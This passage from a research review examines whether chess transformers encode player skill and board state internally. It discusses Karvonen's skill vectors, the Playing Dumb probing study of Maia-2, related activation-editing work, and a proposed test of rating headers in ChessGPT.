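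Adding the vector could still help indirectly. Weak players reach stranger positions than strong ones, so the difference between the two averages may partly reflect how familiar a position is. Adding it might make the model's calculations more reliable in general, including its board tracking. Even in ordinary games, 99.6 percent accuracy per square means about one wrong square per four positions on average, and random openings could cause more errors.

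Karvonen could have tested this by running the board probes on the random games with and without the skill vector. If the model played better while its board accuracy stayed the same, the case for restored effort would be strong. He doesn't report this comparison, or how often the model made illegal moves in those games with and without the vector. The 98 percent minimum for legal moves doesn't help much, because at exactly that rate more than half of 40-move games would include an illegal move.

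A newer study, *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), makes the effort explanation more plausible. It examined Maia-2, a chess transformer that predicts human moves and takes the players' ratings as a separate input. The study kept the positions and weights fixed and varied only the rating, over 11 levels from below 1,100 to 2,000 and above. It used positions where the model blundered at the lowest rating and found the best move at higher ones.

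Linear probes identified 172 features of the position, such as a threatened piece or a fork, with an average accuracy of about 96 percent, which was almost the same at every rating. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93 percent accurate when tested at the lowest. The model evidently had much the same information about the board when it blundered as when it played well.

Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which turns the activations into moves. They trained a separate version for each of 71 features, using only positions where the best move dealt with that feature. At ratings below 1,200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4 to 82.8 percent. This overstates how easily the model could use the information in its activations, because the choice of training positions indicated what kind of move to look for. On positions where the best move depended on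 other features, the retrained layers mostly did worse than the original.

A second method, which needed no retraining, amplified internal signals associated with the relevant feature. This raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings to 42.7 percent. Amplifying randomly chosen signals raised it only to 16.3 percent, so disturbing the model's signals can't by itself explain the gain.

Maia-2 can therefore play badly without losing its information about the board. Karvonen's models may do the same after a random opening, but they have to reconstruct the position from the moves and can get it wrong, whereas Maia-2 receives it directly.

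It is also unclear why the skill vector recovered only half of the lost score. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen's blog post about the experiment, suggests that the models may play poorly in positions unlike their training games, or that the vector may be too crude to bring out all their ability. Adding the vector at a fixed strength could also be part of the problem. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, found that edits to a chess transformer's activations should shrink exponentially as the input gets longer to keep the output valid. If skill vectors behave similarly, a single α can't suit both move 11 and move 60.

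### Decoding, use and control by text

Karvonen's experiments bear on two claims that are easy to run together with a third, about headers.

| Claim | Suitable test | Evidence from Karvonen's models |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher can decode the players' skill from the activations | Compare probes on trained and random networks | Strong for clearly weak and clearly strong players after turn 25 |
| The model uses this information to choose moves | Change it and measure the play | Fairly strong, especially from random positions |
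| A rating header changes this information | Vary the header above the same moves and apply the probe | None, because the models can't receive a header |

Adding a vector doesn't fully show that the model uses its estimate of player skill in ordinary games, because the change may be larger than any an ordinary game produces. The experiment with random openings comes closest to a natural demonstration, because the moves alone changed both the probe's output and the quality of play.

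Neither result applies to rating headers, because a model that estimates skill from the moves may still not have learned to use a rating tag, as ChessGPT's results suggest.

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the skill probe. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) states that chess language models adapt to the quality of earlier moves, and cites previous probing work for the claim that they estimate player strength. Other follow-up studies are about how the models represent the board. Mei, in *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, proposes an algorithm by which a similar model might track the pieces. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, edited a chess model's representation of the board and checked whether its moves were legal on the edited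 board. They report that edits based on linear probes succeeded 88 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for a more elaborate method. This supports Karvonen's choice of a simple technique, but it is not evidence for his conclusions about skill.

Playing strength can also vary smoothly along a line between two vectors. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025) represented each player with a learned style vector and, for 100 pairs of a weak and a strong player, blended the two vectors in different proportions. The resulting artificial players had intermediate strength.

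A stated rating can also change how a network calculates its moves, beyond influencing its final choice among them. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, varied the rating given to Maia-3, a successor to Maia-2, from 700 to 2,500. He switched off each of its 128 attention heads (the components that combine information from different squares) in turn and measured the effect on particular moves. As the rating rose, the heads that mattered lay deeper in the network on average. The shift was 0.88 of a layer in an eight-layer network for knight forks that attack king and queen, and smaller for blunders and quiet moves.

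Maia-2, Maia-3 and Allie each have a dedicated input for the rating, so they do not have to learn to find it in text. No published study appears to have measured a model's internal estimate of skill while varying a rating header.

ChessGPT would be a suitable model for that experiment, since its weights are public and its training games included rating tags. The researcher would train a skill probe on games with the headers removed, because a probe trained with headers might just learn to recognise the digits. The researcher would then put different ratings above the same moves and record the probe's skill estimate and the quality of the model's next move.

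If the probe's output stayed the same, the header probably would not be affecting the model's estimate of skill. If the output changed but the moves didn't, the model would be encoding the rating without using it to choose moves, which is plausible for ChessGPT because it later supplied usable rating information to UniMaia. If both changed, the researcher could subtract the header's effect along the skill direction and see whether the moves returned to normal. The measurements should begin within the first few moves.
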